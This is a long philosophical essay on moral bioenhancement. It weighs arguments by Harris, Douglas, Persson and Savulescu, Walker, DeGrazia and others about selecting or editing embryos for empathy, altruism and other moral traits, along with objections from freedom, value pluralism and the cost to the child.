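### Three hard cases

An unusually empathetic judge may be a worse judge, because she may feel more for the victim weeping in the courtroom than for the defendant's children at home, and pass a longer sentence than the crime deserves. Experiments suggest that empathy can lead people to put one person's interests unfairly ahead of others'. In 1995 Daniel Batson and colleagues told students about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and let them move her up a waiting list ahead of children with a stronger claim to treatment. About three-quarters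 of the students who had tried to imagine Sheri's feelings moved her up, compared with a third of those who had tried to stay objective.

Douglas can explain what went wrong, because he thinks good motives vary with a person's role. Love may be the best motive for a parent, but a judge needs legal reasoning. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, accept that sympathy focuses too much on visible suffering and needs to be combined with sound judgement. Walker's list of virtues gives less guidance, because the judge has become more caring but less just, and the list doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other. The case fits Harris's view best. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, quote a later article in which he insists that people who claim to act morally must be able to defend what they do, and that "I just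 felt like it" is not a defence.

A less aggressive person might fail to defend somebody. Douglas concedes that when one person attacks another in the street, impulsive aggression "may be exactly what is required". In 1981 Ted Huston and colleagues compared 32 Californians who had stepped in to stop crimes such as muggings with similar people who had not. Those who stepped in were bigger, better trained for emergencies, and more likely to describe themselves as aggressive. The study was small, but it suggests that people who help in a fight are not always gentle.

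Douglas's phrase "taken in sum" resolves most cases in which a usually harmful trait sometimes motivates good acts. A man with a violent temper loses it far more often than he comes across a mugging, so weakening his temper would improve his motives overall, even if it made him less likely to intervene. The same change would probably do nothing for a timid person. A definition based on behaviour is harder to apply here, because the available records cover assaults but not failures to help.

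The loyal official in an unjust regime is the hardest case. He is honest, conscientious and kind to his colleagues, and he keeps accurate lists of the people the police will deport. His truthfulness and reliability only make him more useful to his employers. More altruism may not help either if he feels it only for his own side. Persson and Savulescu think the human sense of morality evolved mostly for use within groups, so on their account it would have to extend to outsiders as well as become stronger.

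Better reasoning might help the official recognize the wrong being done, but education doesn't guarantee this. Eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, points out that the Nazi bureaucracy divided responsibility in a way that made it easy for ordinary people to take part. Different institutions might have done more than genetic modification to stop this official.

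All three cases are harder for parents than for adults who are choosing for themselves. These adults know their own temper and job, and could presumably stop taking a pill. Parents don't know whether an embryo will grow up to be a judge, a nurse or the subject of a dictator. Good motives plausibly depend on circumstances, so parents can only judge which motives would be good in an average life. That counts against selecting for loyalty or obedience, whose value depends almost entirely on who gives the orders.

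### Weakening an emotion only where it is bad

Harris doubts that anyone could weaken a bad emotion without also weakening good ones of the same kind. He draws on the philosopher Peter Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment", which treats strong negative feelings towards wrongdoers as part of taking other people seriously. Someone who felt no strong aversion to a friend's torturer would lack something that morality needs. If hatred of torturers and hatred of a racial group depend on the same system in the brain, a drug or gene that dampened one would dampen both. Harris calls this a "baby and bathwater" problem. He would welcome an intervention precise enough to avoid it, but doesn't expect one.

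Douglas replies that the problem doesn't arise for every emotion. Xenophobia normally contributes nothing to good conduct, so people lose nothing by having less of it. Self-love, love of family and even envy do some good in moderation, so the aim must be to adjust them to suit the person. Many medical treatments are just as imprecise and do harm at too high a dose, but doctors use them carefully rather than give up medicine. In Douglas's view, Harris has shown only that moral enhancement would sometimes be wrong.

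Douglas takes more seriously the worry that attempts at moral enhancement would usually make people worse, because those in charge are reckless or mistaken about what is good. José Delgado, a Yale physiologist, hoped in 1969 that brain stimulation would produce a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months other scientists were recommending it to quell civil rights riots, and some later used it to try to "cure" homosexuality. Heinrich Himmler thought morality required him to suppress sympathy for Jews. But parents also work directly on their children's feelings when they punish hitting and reward sharing, and Douglas sees little sign that this makes children worse.

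The comparison with medicine works better for drugs than for genes, because a doctor can lower the dose if a patient becomes too passive, but nobody can adjust an embryo's genes twenty years later. Persson and Savulescu answer that a stronger sense of justice would keep anger in proportion to the offence, but nobody has built a genetic score for a sense of justice.

Harris's objection is less worrying for embryo selection because the effects are so small. Even on an optimistic estimate, choosing the embryo predicted to be least antisocial out of ten would reduce antisocial tendencies by about 0.3 standard deviations, and nearly everyone would still be angry enough at torturers. The objection is much more serious for powerful drugs or for edits to many genes at once.

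### Strengthening one trait alone

The philosopher Nicholas Agar worries about strengthening good traits one at a time. *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?* (Drake, 2016) sets out his argument to answer it. Agar thinks sound moral judgement comes from a balance between several capacities, including empathy for people in general, deeper empathy for people close to us, reasoning, and the commitment to act on our conclusions. In his view, raising a psychopath's empathy to a normal level might improve the psychopath's judgement, but raising a normal person's empathy would make that person's judgement worse.

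In Agar's example, a mother steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for a better education for her child. She has plenty of love but too little concern for strangers to balance it. Agar also thinks that people with an exceptional ability to understand moral arguments and act on them could become terrorists.

Drake replies that Agar overlooks people whose empathy is above average but not extreme. Empathy varies continuously, and a person can have more than average and still be within the normal range. Archbishop Desmond Tutu struggled not to cry out as he listened to victims at South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, yet he also felt for the white officers who had done wrong. This empathy seems to have improved his judgement. Women on average have more empathy than men and give more to charity, and people don't generally take this as a sign of bad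 judgement.

Drake also questions whether Agar should trust normal judgement. He describes a parent who spends $160,000 to send a child to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when Pennsylvania State University would cost $120,000. The difference would have vaccinated 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa against several deadly diseases, at $14.21 per child. Most people see nothing wrong with the parent's choice, although stealing the dialysis machine would probably have hurt far fewer people.

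Drake is right that a modest increase in empathy need not be dangerous. But his examples are less convincing about what happens when only one trait changes, because Tutu also had courage and good sense. The difference in empathy between men and women is also uncertain. In 1983 Nancy Eisenberg and Randy Lennon found that it was large when people described their own empathy but mostly absent when researchers measured their bodily reactions.

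Editing carries a greater risk of imbalance and unexpected side effects than selection does, but selection would still make extreme cases more common. If it raised altruism by 0.3 standard deviations, the share of selected children who were more than two standard deviations above average would rise from about 2.3% to about 4.5%. Whether that is welcome depends on if those children would turn out more like Tutu or more like Agar's terrorists.

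### Disagreement about what is good

Even a clinic that could adjust every trait precisely would need to know what to aim for. According to Pavarini and colleagues, people's ideas of what to enhance range from obedience, loyalty and respect for authority to compassion and openness. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow objects that calling a change "moral enhancement" already assumes a disputed view of acting morally. He adds that if a change of mood is enough, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can also make people more moral. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, the plan for a recent review of the arguments, still lists the lack of agreement about right and wrong among the main criticisms.

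DeGrazia (2015), in *Ethical Reflections on Genetic Enhancement with the Aim of Enlarging Altruism*, considers and rejects an objection from moral pluralism. The objection is that people disagree about values and have no authoritative way to settle who is right, so policy should respect their differences. On this view, every reasonable person can see that a disease is bad, but reasonable people don't all agree on which traits are virtues, so selecting for one imposes a particular view of ethics.

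DeGrazia answers that parents already pass on disputed values to their children, and may do so as long as the children can later think for themselves. He also denies that the value of altruism is disputed. Even libertarians who hold that the rich owe the poor nothing are likely to agree that helping the poor is admirable. He proposes raising people only to a level of altruism that some human beings already have.

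This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that altruism is a virtue, but a clinic would also have to decide how much altruism to aim for. The parent in Drake's example has $40,000 to spend either on a slightly better university or on 2,815 vaccinations. A strict utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, would tell the parent to pay for the vaccinations. Many other people, who also call altruism a virtue, would think it wrong to sacrifice a child's education for strangers. DeGrazia allows some partiality towards loved ones but doesn't say how much. His examples of highly altruistic people include Mother Teresa, Bono, Bill Gates and the philosopher Peter Singer, who would be unlikely to agree on the right amount.

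Altruism and justice also conflict with loyalty. Persson and Savulescu accept that strengthening them would weaken family ties, but only where those ties lead to nepotism or other unjust favouritism, which they think would be no loss. Yet people disagree about when favouritism becomes unjust. In the 1990s the management researcher Fons Trompenaars asked employees in many countries to imagine that a friend had hit a pedestrian while speeding, and that they could protect the friend by lying in court. More than nine in ten Americans and Swiss said they would not lie, compared with about a third of Venezuelans and South Koreans. The respondents worked in business and were not random samples of their countries, but such large differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

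A weaker form of DeGrazia's reply still holds. If most people have too little altruism, parents can make an improvement by choosing slightly more of it, even without knowing the ideal amount. Embryo selection would only ever have a small effect. But the claim that most people have too little altruism is stronger than the claim that altruism is a virtue, and a libertarian who admires generosity need not accept the stronger claim. The reply is also less useful to parents who are very generous themselves, or to anyone planning the larger changes that editing might one day allow.

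DeGrazia's general definition of enhancement doesn't resolve the disagreement, because he lets whoever authorises a change judge whether it is an improvement. By that standard, suppressing Himmler's sympathy for Jews would have been an enhancement. Such a permissive definition is useful for describing what people are trying to do, but not for deciding whether they should do it.

### Whether better thinking is enough

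Harris fears that using science to target moral feelings would threaten freedom, and he also thinks it is unnecessary. He argues that racism, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs about other groups, and that the obvious remedy for a false belief is education, perhaps with help from cognitive enhancement. In his view, education, public disapproval and new laws have reduced racism dramatically over the past hundred years without drugs or genetic modification.

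Douglas answers that treatments often work without treating the cause. Painkillers relieve pain from an injury that hasn't healed, and gradual exposure can reduce a fear of spiders even in patients who still believe the spiders are poisonous. He also cites evidence that automatic racial bias is largely separate from conscious stereotypes. Later research has weakened that evidence, though not his general point. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies and found that procedures that changed people's scores on tests of automatic bias did not reliably change their behavior.

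The stronger reply to Harris appeals to weakness of will, the failure to do what one believes one should. Harris himself says that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know to be right. Douglas describes a judge, James, who grew up in a racist home and knows that his feelings still incline him towards harsher sentences for black defendants. James's beliefs are already correct, so a drug that weakened these feelings might help him more than another course on prejudice.

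Persson and Savulescu make the same point about generosity. Harris wrote that someone who feels little sympathy for the world's poor doesn't have a moral problem, because "I just have to know what's right". He recommends "stiffening the sinews" for weakness of will, and Persson and Savulescu ask what that could mean except strengthening the motive to do right. They want people to feel more sympathy when there is a reason for it, which requires people to notice the reason first, so they also reject his picture of enhanced sympathy as a feeling that overrides reason.

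A study of professional ethicists supports them. In 2014 Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust reported that 60% of the American ethics professors they surveyed thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. This difference in opinion was not matched by a clear difference in behavior. At their last evening meal, 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference small enough to be chance.

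Harris is therefore wrong that cognitive enhancement is enough, though he may still be right about where to spend money. Ordinary methods can work on feelings too. Douglas describes a man who keeps cheating on his partner and tells his friends he will no longer go to a certain bar, so that he would be embarrassed to be seen there. DeGrazia, who defends genetic enhancement of altruism in principle, accepts that education and good leadership might make it unnecessary. He adds that this possibility matters less for embryo selection than for editing, because selection needs much less new research.

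### Whether the two can be separated

Harris and his critics mostly assume that cognitive and moral enhancement are different things. Carter and Gordon argue that neither makes sense as an aim without the other, though they don't claim that achieving one is enough to achieve the other. On their view, cognitive enhancement aims at a flourishing mind, which takes more than a store of facts. They imagine Derek, who has memorised huge quantities of sports statistics but can no longer hold a conversation or make everyday decisions. Despite his knowledge, Derek lacks wisdom. Since wisdom includes knowing how to live well, and most philosophers think it incompatible with wickedness, aiming at it means aiming at a moral good.

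Some argue that a person cannot improve morally without improving some of their thinking. On this view, being good involves feeling gratitude, anger and compassion at the right times, and many philosophers hold that such feelings include judgements. Being angry with someone, for example, is at least partly judging that they have done wrong.

Carter and Gordon are persuasive about human excellence, but less persuasive about the products people can buy. A company that sells an intelligence score isn't aiming at wisdom, and Derek might do very well on the short reasoning test that Herasight's score is based on. The judgements involved in anger or gratitude are also mostly not difficult, since a person with an IQ of 90 can see that somebody has done them a favour.

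Pavarini and colleagues reviewed the evidence from psychology and concluded that the distinction between cognitive and moral enhancement is "more apparent than real". In one study, people who had slept badly cheated more on a trivia test. In another, children's helpfulness predicted their school results as teenagers, and adding their early school results did not improve the prediction. In a third, people who had just recalled feeling grateful were more willing to wait for a larger reward.

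Some of this evidence is weak. Several of the studies assume that self-control tires like a muscle, so that people are more likely to cheat or less likely to help after a tiring mental task. In 2016, two years before the review, 23 laboratories jointly tested that idea on more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect. Pavarini and colleagues also say that the link is not simple, since brilliant people commit terrible crimes and people of modest ability can be very good.

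Traits can affect each other and still be separable, as height and weight are. The genetic correlation between intelligence and antisocial behaviour is −0.40, which is far too weak to guarantee that parents who select for more of one will get less of the other. Selecting directly against antisocial behaviour could in theory reduce it about three times as much as selecting for intelligence would.

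Carter and Gordon propose asking what each trait would do and whether it would lead people to treat each other better or worse, instead of asking whether an enhancement is cognitive or moral. This works well for traits that are both, such as self-control, which helps a child revise for an exam and later helps the adult keep a promise or resist a bribe. Self-control would also help a loyal official carry out harmful orders on time.

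## The case for choosing moral traits and the question of who benefits

Most writers on moral enhancement have drugs in mind, and only a few have worked out what parents might do with genes. In *Should we select for genetic moral enhancement?*, Faust (2008) imagined a haplotype, a set of gene variants close together on a chromosome that usually pass from parent to child as a block. Faust called it MoralKinder, or MK+, and supposed that a minority of people carry it naturally. In the running example, it encourages people to refrain from stealing, but readers may substitute any rule or virtue they prefer, which sets aside the disagreement about what is good.

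Suppose a couple have five healthy embryos and one of them carries MK+. They have to choose one, and it is hard to see whom they would wrong by choosing that one. It is harder to say whether they are obliged to. The benefit of a child who doesn't steal goes mainly to the people the child would otherwise have stolen from, so any such duty would largely be a duty to strangers. The trait might also harm the child. Faust would want studies to check that MK+ children don't develop more mental illness or addiction because of the social pressure of taking principled stands.

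### Walker's project and its critics

Faust built on Mark Walker's essay *Genetic Virtue* (2003), which describes a brawl where about 90 Canadian teenagers fought with bats and knives, leaving one dead and three in critical condition. It happened in a well-off part of a rich country, so Walker doubts that poverty explains it. Every known society has had murders, however it raised its children, and Walker infers that human nature is responsible for some of the evil in the world. If so, better upbringing can reduce evil but not end it.

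Walker's Genetic Virtue Project, which he developed further in *Enhancing genetic virtue* (2009), would divide the work among three professions. Philosophers would describe how people with the virtues of truthfulness, justice and caring behave. They disagree, however, about whether a truthful person may lie to an aunt about her dress, or to Nazis about fugitives in the house. Psychologists would turn the descriptions into tests, use studies of twins and adopted children to estimate how much genes matter, and check whether each virtue is a single trait, since caring for one's family and caring for strangers might have little in common. Geneticists would then look for the variants involved, and clinics could use the results to select or edit embryos.

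All this assumes that people have stable characters, which some psychologists and philosophers doubt. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Sceptics conclude that behaviour depends on the situation and not on character. Walker replies that obedience to authority may be a trait that most people share. But if everybody had a trait to the same degree, parents would have nothing to choose between. The 14 people who refused to go on are better evidence for the project, since they presumably differed in some way from those who obeyed.

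Walker uses his comparison with moral education to answer the objection that people born with a head start in virtue would deserve less credit for it. He imagines identical twins, Jill and Lil, raised in different adoptive families. Jill becomes good despite vicious role models, while Lil has every encouragement. Jill may deserve more praise, but nobody would conclude that parents should stop teaching their children to be good.

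Critics have mostly found the science weaker than the ethics. The political scientist Larry Arnhart thinks Walker handles the ethical objections in an informed way but never shows that there are any genes to work with. In *Can Virtue be Genetically Engineered?* (2010), he finds only two possible examples in Walker's 2009 article. One is a dopamine receptor gene that two 1996 studies linked to novelty seeking, though a 2002 review found only a small connection. The other is antisocial personality disorder, for which Walker cited evidence of heritability that didn't identify any genes.

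Walker's journal printed several replies in 2010, which went online in 2016. In *The tempting illusion of genetic virtue*, the cell biologist Athena Andreadis complained that Walker listed the difficulties while implying that none was serious. The 2003 essay similarly mentions the possibility that virtues are heritable but that geneticists won't be able to find or control the genes, and calls this unlikely.

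The critics were right about the genetics of the time. Researchers often tested one promising gene in a small sample, and many of their findings have not been replicated. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues used data from hundreds of thousands of people to check 18 genes that earlier studies had linked to depression, and found that these genes were no more strongly associated with it than other genes were. The larger studies that replaced this approach support a much weaker version of Walker's project, in which a clinic could at best slightly shift the odds of antisocial behaviour. Researchers have not done comparable studies of truthfulness or justice.

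Arnhart also asks whose idea of virtue parents would follow. Walker admires Gandhi's pacifism, but a parent from a military family might want a child with a soldier's courage. Walker seems to let parents decide. He even allows that parents who later changed their minds about virtue could send a truthful, caring child to a "remedial camp" to become the opposite. Arnhart finds this hard to reconcile with Walker's evident belief that some standards of virtue last.

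In *Objecting to the Genetic Virtue Program*, the historian Jamie Bronstein grants that a lack of virtue may be the central ethical problem of the century, but thinks better socialisation may be the key. History gives this some support. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that England's annual homicide rate fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century, and genetic change can hardly account for that. In his rejoinder, *In defense of the Genetic Virtue Program*, Walker answers that he never denied that upbringing could achieve more and had recommended improving it. He is also surprised at how little his critics said about his overall aim of reducing evil.

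The philosopher Russell Blackford does agree with Walker, in *Genetically engineered people*, that genetic and environmental ways of encouraging virtue do not differ morally. Even if they are right, the two approaches differ in how well they work. A good school can help children who are already born, and it doesn't depend on a future discovery.

### Altruism and the ability to picture distant need

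DeGrazia has a narrower aim than Walker. He thinks people do too little for strangers partly because their desire to help is too weak and partly because they don't picture the need clearly enough. He therefore considers genes for a stronger disposition to altruism and a greater ability to vividly picture the needs of distant strangers. He counts this ability as cognitive, so his proposal combines moral and cognitive enhancement.

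A 2007 experiment suggests why imagination matters. Deborah Small and colleagues paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. The two groups were presumably equally generous, so someone with a better imagination might respond to the statistics as most people respond to Rokia. But a vivid grasp of other people's needs would not be enough on its own, because it would be just as useful to a swindler.

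DeGrazia considers embryo selection, gene editing of eggs, sperm or embryos, and gene editing of consenting adults. He finds nothing inherently wrong with any of these methods, assuming they are safe, effective and available to everyone who wants them. He leaves open whether a society would be wise to pursue them, and he thinks the United States should first provide everyone with decent health insurance. His evidence that specific genes affect moral traits is a 2011 study of one gene involved in dopamine, and findings of this kind have tended not to replicate.

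### Choosing a child for other people's sake

People who defend ranking embryos usually argue from the child's interests. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, the 2026 literature review, found that they often appeal to procreative beneficence. That principle considers only how well the child's own life will go, so it justifies selecting for intelligence fairly well but is an awkward justification for selecting moral traits.

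Douglas and Devolder (2013), in *Procreative Altruism*, imagine a couple choosing between two embryos that would become Paul and Liza. Paul's genes would incline him to free-ride, so he would be more likely than most people to break a promise when nobody would find out. Both children would have good lives, but Paul's would be somewhat better for him, while Liza would do much more for other people. Procreative beneficence favours Paul, yet the parents seem to have a good reason to choose Liza.

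To account for that reason, Douglas and Devolder propose *procreative altruism*. It holds that parents who are going to have a child, and can select which one, have "significant moral reason" to choose a child whose existence they can expect to contribute more to others' well-being, or detract less from it, than any alternative child's would. They would add this to a principle about the child's own good, but they don't say how much weight each should have. They point out that parents already raise their children to be considerate as well as happy. For example, a father who finds his son has stolen a bicycle makes him return it, even though the boy would be better off keeping it.

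The non-identity problem doesn't weaken this reason, because the people Paul would cheat will exist whichever embryo the parents choose. *Harms to "Others" and the Selection Against Disability View* uses the same point to examine whether parents should select against disability. If reasons to help or avoid harming particular people are the strongest kind, as McMahan and Savulescu think, the parents' reason to choose Liza could be stronger than their reason to choose a child who would merely have a better life. But parents also have special obligations to their own children. Douglas and Devolder question whether those obligations apply before the child exists, but allow that they might.

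Procreative altruism also covers traits that have nothing to do with morality. The philosopher Jakob Elster suggested that parents have a reason to prefer a child who can donate blood to anyone over one who can receive it from anyone. Applied to intelligence, the principle gives parents a reason to prefer a child who might invent a better battery, but also a reason not to pay for a seven-point IQ advantage whose main effect is to win a scholarship that would otherwise go to a neighbour's child.

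The two aims differ in degree. An intelligent child's health and earnings benefit the child first and other people second. Honesty and generosity usually benefit other people first, although honest people also gain friends and a good reputation. The two principles can favour different children. Douglas and Devolder give the example of a society that discriminates against women, where a son could expect a better life but a daughter might help to correct a shortage of girls and undermine sexist attitudes. They use this example to answer the possible objection that the principles agree so often that procreative altruism adds nothing.

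### What a good character may cost its owner

Choosing Liza because she will be useful to other people looks like using a child as a means. Douglas and Devolder reply that parents often have a child partly for someone else's sake, such as to give an existing child a companion, and that this is acceptable if they also value the new child as an end in itself. Liza cannot complain that she was denied Paul's more comfortable life, since her only alternative was not to be born. If the parents instead edited a tendency to free-ride out of Paul's embryo, they would make Paul himself slightly worse off. That still seems permissible, because parents also make a child slightly worse off when they teach the child to keep promises.

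The size of the sacrifice matters, however. Parents may reasonably accept that an honest child will miss a few opportunities, but not that a generous one will probably develop severe depression. Douglas and Devolder note that their principle is compatible with always putting the child's well-being first and considering other people only to break ties. This ordering would protect the child completely but make the principle nearly useless, because two embryos hardly ever have exactly equal prospects.

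Children chosen for moral traits would probably be easier to exploit. Anomaly and colleagues say that agreeable and conscientious people make good friends and partners, but that free riders may take advantage of their trust. This may lower their pay. In 2012 Timothy Judge and colleagues found that American men who were one standard deviation below average in agreeableness earned about 18% more than men who were one standard deviation above it. Among women the gap was about 5%. If embryo selection could raise a boy's agreeableness by 0.3 standard deviations, the optimistic figure for antisocial behaviour, he might earn about 3% less, a much smaller loss than most parents would accept if he wanted to be a teacher.

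The other drawback is distress. A very altruistic person may suffer from knowing how many people are in misery, especially if she can do little about it. DeGrazia answers that an embryo selected for altruism would otherwise never have grown into a person, and that a life with some extra distress is clearly better than no life. This argument proves less than it seems to, because parents who deliberately chose an embryo with cystic fibrosis could make the same defence.

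He also replies that altruism probably doesn't make a life worse on balance, and the argument for editing depends on this reply. Helping people brings satisfaction, and someone with no money to spare can give time. He thinks it would be hard to show that his models of altruism, such as Mother Teresa and Bill Gates, are worse off for caring. Since more altruism would benefit humanity, he puts the burden of proof on the critic.

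Some evidence supports him. In 2008 Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues gave people $5 or $20 in the morning and told them to spend it either on themselves or on others. By the evening, those who had spent it on others were happier. The experiment had only 46 participants, but a larger test in 2020 gave broadly similar results. His examples are less convincing. Gates can pay for a vaccination campaign when the thought of sick children upsets him, whereas a nurse on an understaffed ward can only work another shift. Mother Teresa's private letters describe decades of inner darkness, though she attributed it to losing her sense of God's presence.

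The nurse is more like the people the philosopher Katherine Ward worries about. In *Too good for this world*, Ward (2024) borrows the idea of a *misfit* from writing on disability. A wheelchair user facing a flight of stairs is a misfit because the trouble comes from the combination of the body and the building. Ward thinks morally enhanced people could be misfits too. They would feel a strong duty to respond to a pandemic or a changing climate and would be driven to act, but no individual can achieve what is needed. The result would be *moral injury*, the lasting distress that some soldiers and health workers feel after taking part in, or failing to prevent, something they believe is wrong.

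DeGrazia's advice to give time instead of money doesn't fully answer this, since a doctor who saves forty patients may still be haunted by the ten who died. But Ward is describing a drastic change in moral sensitivity. A child 0.3 standard deviations more altruistic than average would fit in well enough, as the many people who are naturally like that already do. Walker accepts that discrimination against enhanced children might be a reason not to create them if it were so bad that they couldn't take part in ordinary social life.

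A misfit can also fit in better if her surroundings change. Someone who wants to do her share to address climate change can achieve more in a country where most people want to do the same. How much altruism disadvantages a child therefore depends partly on which traits other parents choose.

### Why parents may leave it to others

A vervet monkey that calls out when it sees a predator warns the others but draws attention to itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains. Human generosity often involves the same trade-off. Suppose people meet at random in pairs, and each can help the other. Someone who helps loses 1 point and gives the other person 3. Altruists always help and free riders never do. When two altruists meet, they gain 2 points each, and when two free riders meet, they gain nothing. If an altruist meets a free rider, the altruist loses 1 and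 the free rider gains 3.

If a share *p* of the population are altruists, an altruist can expect 3*p* − 1 points from each meeting and a free rider can expect 3*p*:

| Share of altruists | Altruist expects | Free rider expects |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | −1 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| One third | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Almost everybody | 2 | 3 |

An altruist does badly among free riders and well among other altruists. Once more than a third of people are altruists, she is better off than anyone in a society of only free riders. But in every row, a free rider scores one point more than an altruist.

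One child hardly changes the share of altruists in a large country, so parents who care only about their own child will prefer a free rider, whatever other parents do. If all parents reason this way, every child gets 0 points instead of the 2 each could have had. This is the reverse of the Garcias' and the Lees' problem, since each family now has a reason not to select for altruism even though everyone would gain if all families did.

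Parents don't have to be completely selfless to escape this. An altruistic child loses 1 point per meeting and gives other people 3, so choosing one is worthwhile for parents who care about a stranger's well-being more than a third as much as their own child's. The biologist William Hamilton's 1964 rule for when evolution favours helping relatives has the same form, with closeness of kinship in place of concern. A third is still a lot to ask, since most parents spend far more than three times as much on their own children as on strangers. Douglas and Devolder admit that parents may have to override their natural inclinations. Even parents who want to live among kinder people can hope that other couples will raise those people.

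Social pressure might help. Faust cites a prediction by LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer that a majority would accept such genetic interventions and create a new ethos that would attract sceptics. But in the game, free riding is just as tempting when 90% of people are altruists as when 10% are. The ethos would therefore have to make selfish choices unpleasant enough to outweigh the point people lose by acting altruistically.

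Altruists do better if they can find each other. Faust considers parents who work out which children lack MK+ and refuse to let their own play with them. Suppose half the children are altruists and three-quarters of an altruist's meetings are with other altruists. An altruist then expects 1.25 points and a free rider only 0.75, so parents have a selfish reason to choose altruism. But the free riders get half what they got when everyone mixed, and some of them are children whose parents could not afford IVF. Faust thinks the divide might take a generation or two to narrow as MK+ spreads.

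Parents could also choose a different trait, reciprocity. Suppose people meet the same partner ten times, and some are *reciprocators*, who help at the first meeting and then copy whatever the partner did last time. Two reciprocators gain 20 points each. A reciprocator who meets a free rider loses 1 point and then stops helping, while the free rider gains 3. Reciprocators do better on average than free riders if more than one person in eighteen is a reciprocator. Gratitude for favours and anger at cheats, the reactions that make up Persson and Savulescu's sense of justice, work in much this way. Parents who fear raising a victim therefore have good reason to prefer a fair child to one who gives without limit.

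Reciprocity does little for the people DeGrazia is most concerned about. A hungry family in Mali or a person born in 2150 will never be able to return a favour. Helping them takes the kind of altruism that parents have the weakest selfish reasons to choose, which is partly why some philosophers have asked whether moral enhancement should be compulsory.

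## Freedom, consent and the shaping of a child's character

Someone who helps a stranger because they cannot do otherwise may deserve no credit for it. Harris builds his best-known objection to moral enhancement on this thought. He takes it from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made humans able to resist temptation "though free to fall". The argument has three steps and a conclusion:

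1. An act is virtuous only if the person chose it.
2. Nobody can choose to do right unless they could have done wrong instead.
3. Some kinds of moral enhancement would make wrongdoing impossible.
4. So those kinds of enhancement would leave no virtue.

Harris says that "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He values the freedom to behave badly so highly that he hopes he would have the courage to choose it over survival. Education doesn't threaten this freedom, because teachers and laws give people reasons to behave well but leave them able to ignore those reasons.

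The third step depends on how strong the enhancement is. Even if embryo selection reduced antisocial tendencies by an optimistic 0.3 standard deviations, nearly four in ten of the selected children would still be more antisocial than the average person. They would be entirely free to do wrong, and some of them would do so.

### Whether better motives remove freedom

Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement can't reduce freedom, whichever theory of freedom is correct. Philosophers disagree about whether people can act freely if earlier causes, such as their genes and upbringing, fully determine what they do. If they can, then someone whose improved motives cause them to act well is as free as someone whose ordinary motives cause them to act badly. If freedom instead requires that causes leave the outcome open, then no enhancement can fully determine what a free person does, which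 limits how well it can work.

A hypnotist who made a man give away his savings could use the same reply, saying that either he had merely replaced one set of causes with another or the man's freedom had limited the hypnosis. Yet nearly everyone would say that the man didn't give the money freely. Philosophers who think determined actions can be free explain that this one wasn't because the man's own judgement played no part in producing it. The second half of the reply also has a gap, since a treatment might cut someone's chance of telling a lie from one in two to one in a thousand, or remove the possibility altogether.

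Harris's worry is better understood as one about reasons. In his later reply, Harris says that being good means choosing not to do wrong on the basis of evidence and argument, and that merely happening to do no evil isn't enough. In an example from Plato, a man borrows a weapon from a friend, who then goes mad and asks for it back. Anna and Ben, say, are both in this man's position, and both have had a treatment that makes them reliable about returning what they borrow. Anna returns things because she cares about their owners, so she keeps the weapon. Ben just feels an urge to return things, so he hands it over. On most days their behaviour would look the same, but only Anna is acting for a good reason. Causes could determine their behaviour equally in both cases, so this difference doesn't depend on whether their behaviour is determined.

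The two-part reply therefore doesn't answer this version of the objection. Persson and Savulescu also argue, more convincingly, that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today. Some wrongs are already psychologically impossible for such people. A loving mother could not bring herself to sell her baby, and nobody thinks she is less free than a mother who finds the offer tempting. This is a good answer if the treatment produces people like Anna rather than people like Ben, and only research on a particular drug or gene could establish that it does.

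Douglas makes a similar distinction. A person who suddenly acquires a powerful desire to give to charity may lose some freedom, because the desire could override what they would otherwise decide. But losing a bias or a temptation seems to increase freedom, since less then stands between a person's judgement and their actions. Douglas adds that a real loss of freedom can still be worth it, because most people would stop a murder if they could, even though this restricts the murderer.

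An embryo hasn't made any decisions that a new desire could override. Two men might have the same even temper, one because he got the genes for it by luck and the other because his parents selected his embryo for those genes. Their brains work in the same way, and they are equally able to lose their tempers. If the first man acts freely when he stays calm, so does the second. Harris's argument therefore gives parents no reason to avoid selection, though it might count against a future edit that made people unlike anyone now alive.

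### The God Machine

In 2012 Savulescu and Persson imagined the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. When somebody is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind within nanoseconds or makes them forget the idea, and they never notice. It doesn't interfere with lesser wrongs such as petty theft and tax evasion.

Persson and Savulescu say that a machine that takes away people's ability to hurt others doesn't count as moral enhancement at all, because it leaves their motives unchanged. A gene that lowers aggression, by contrast, reduces how often people want to hurt others but leaves them able to do it.

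They adapt the idea from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and use it to attack the second step of Harris's argument. Suppose you weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. A device in your brain would have changed your mind if you had started to decide otherwise, but it never activated. You could not have done wrong, yet you seem to deserve as much praise as someone without the device.

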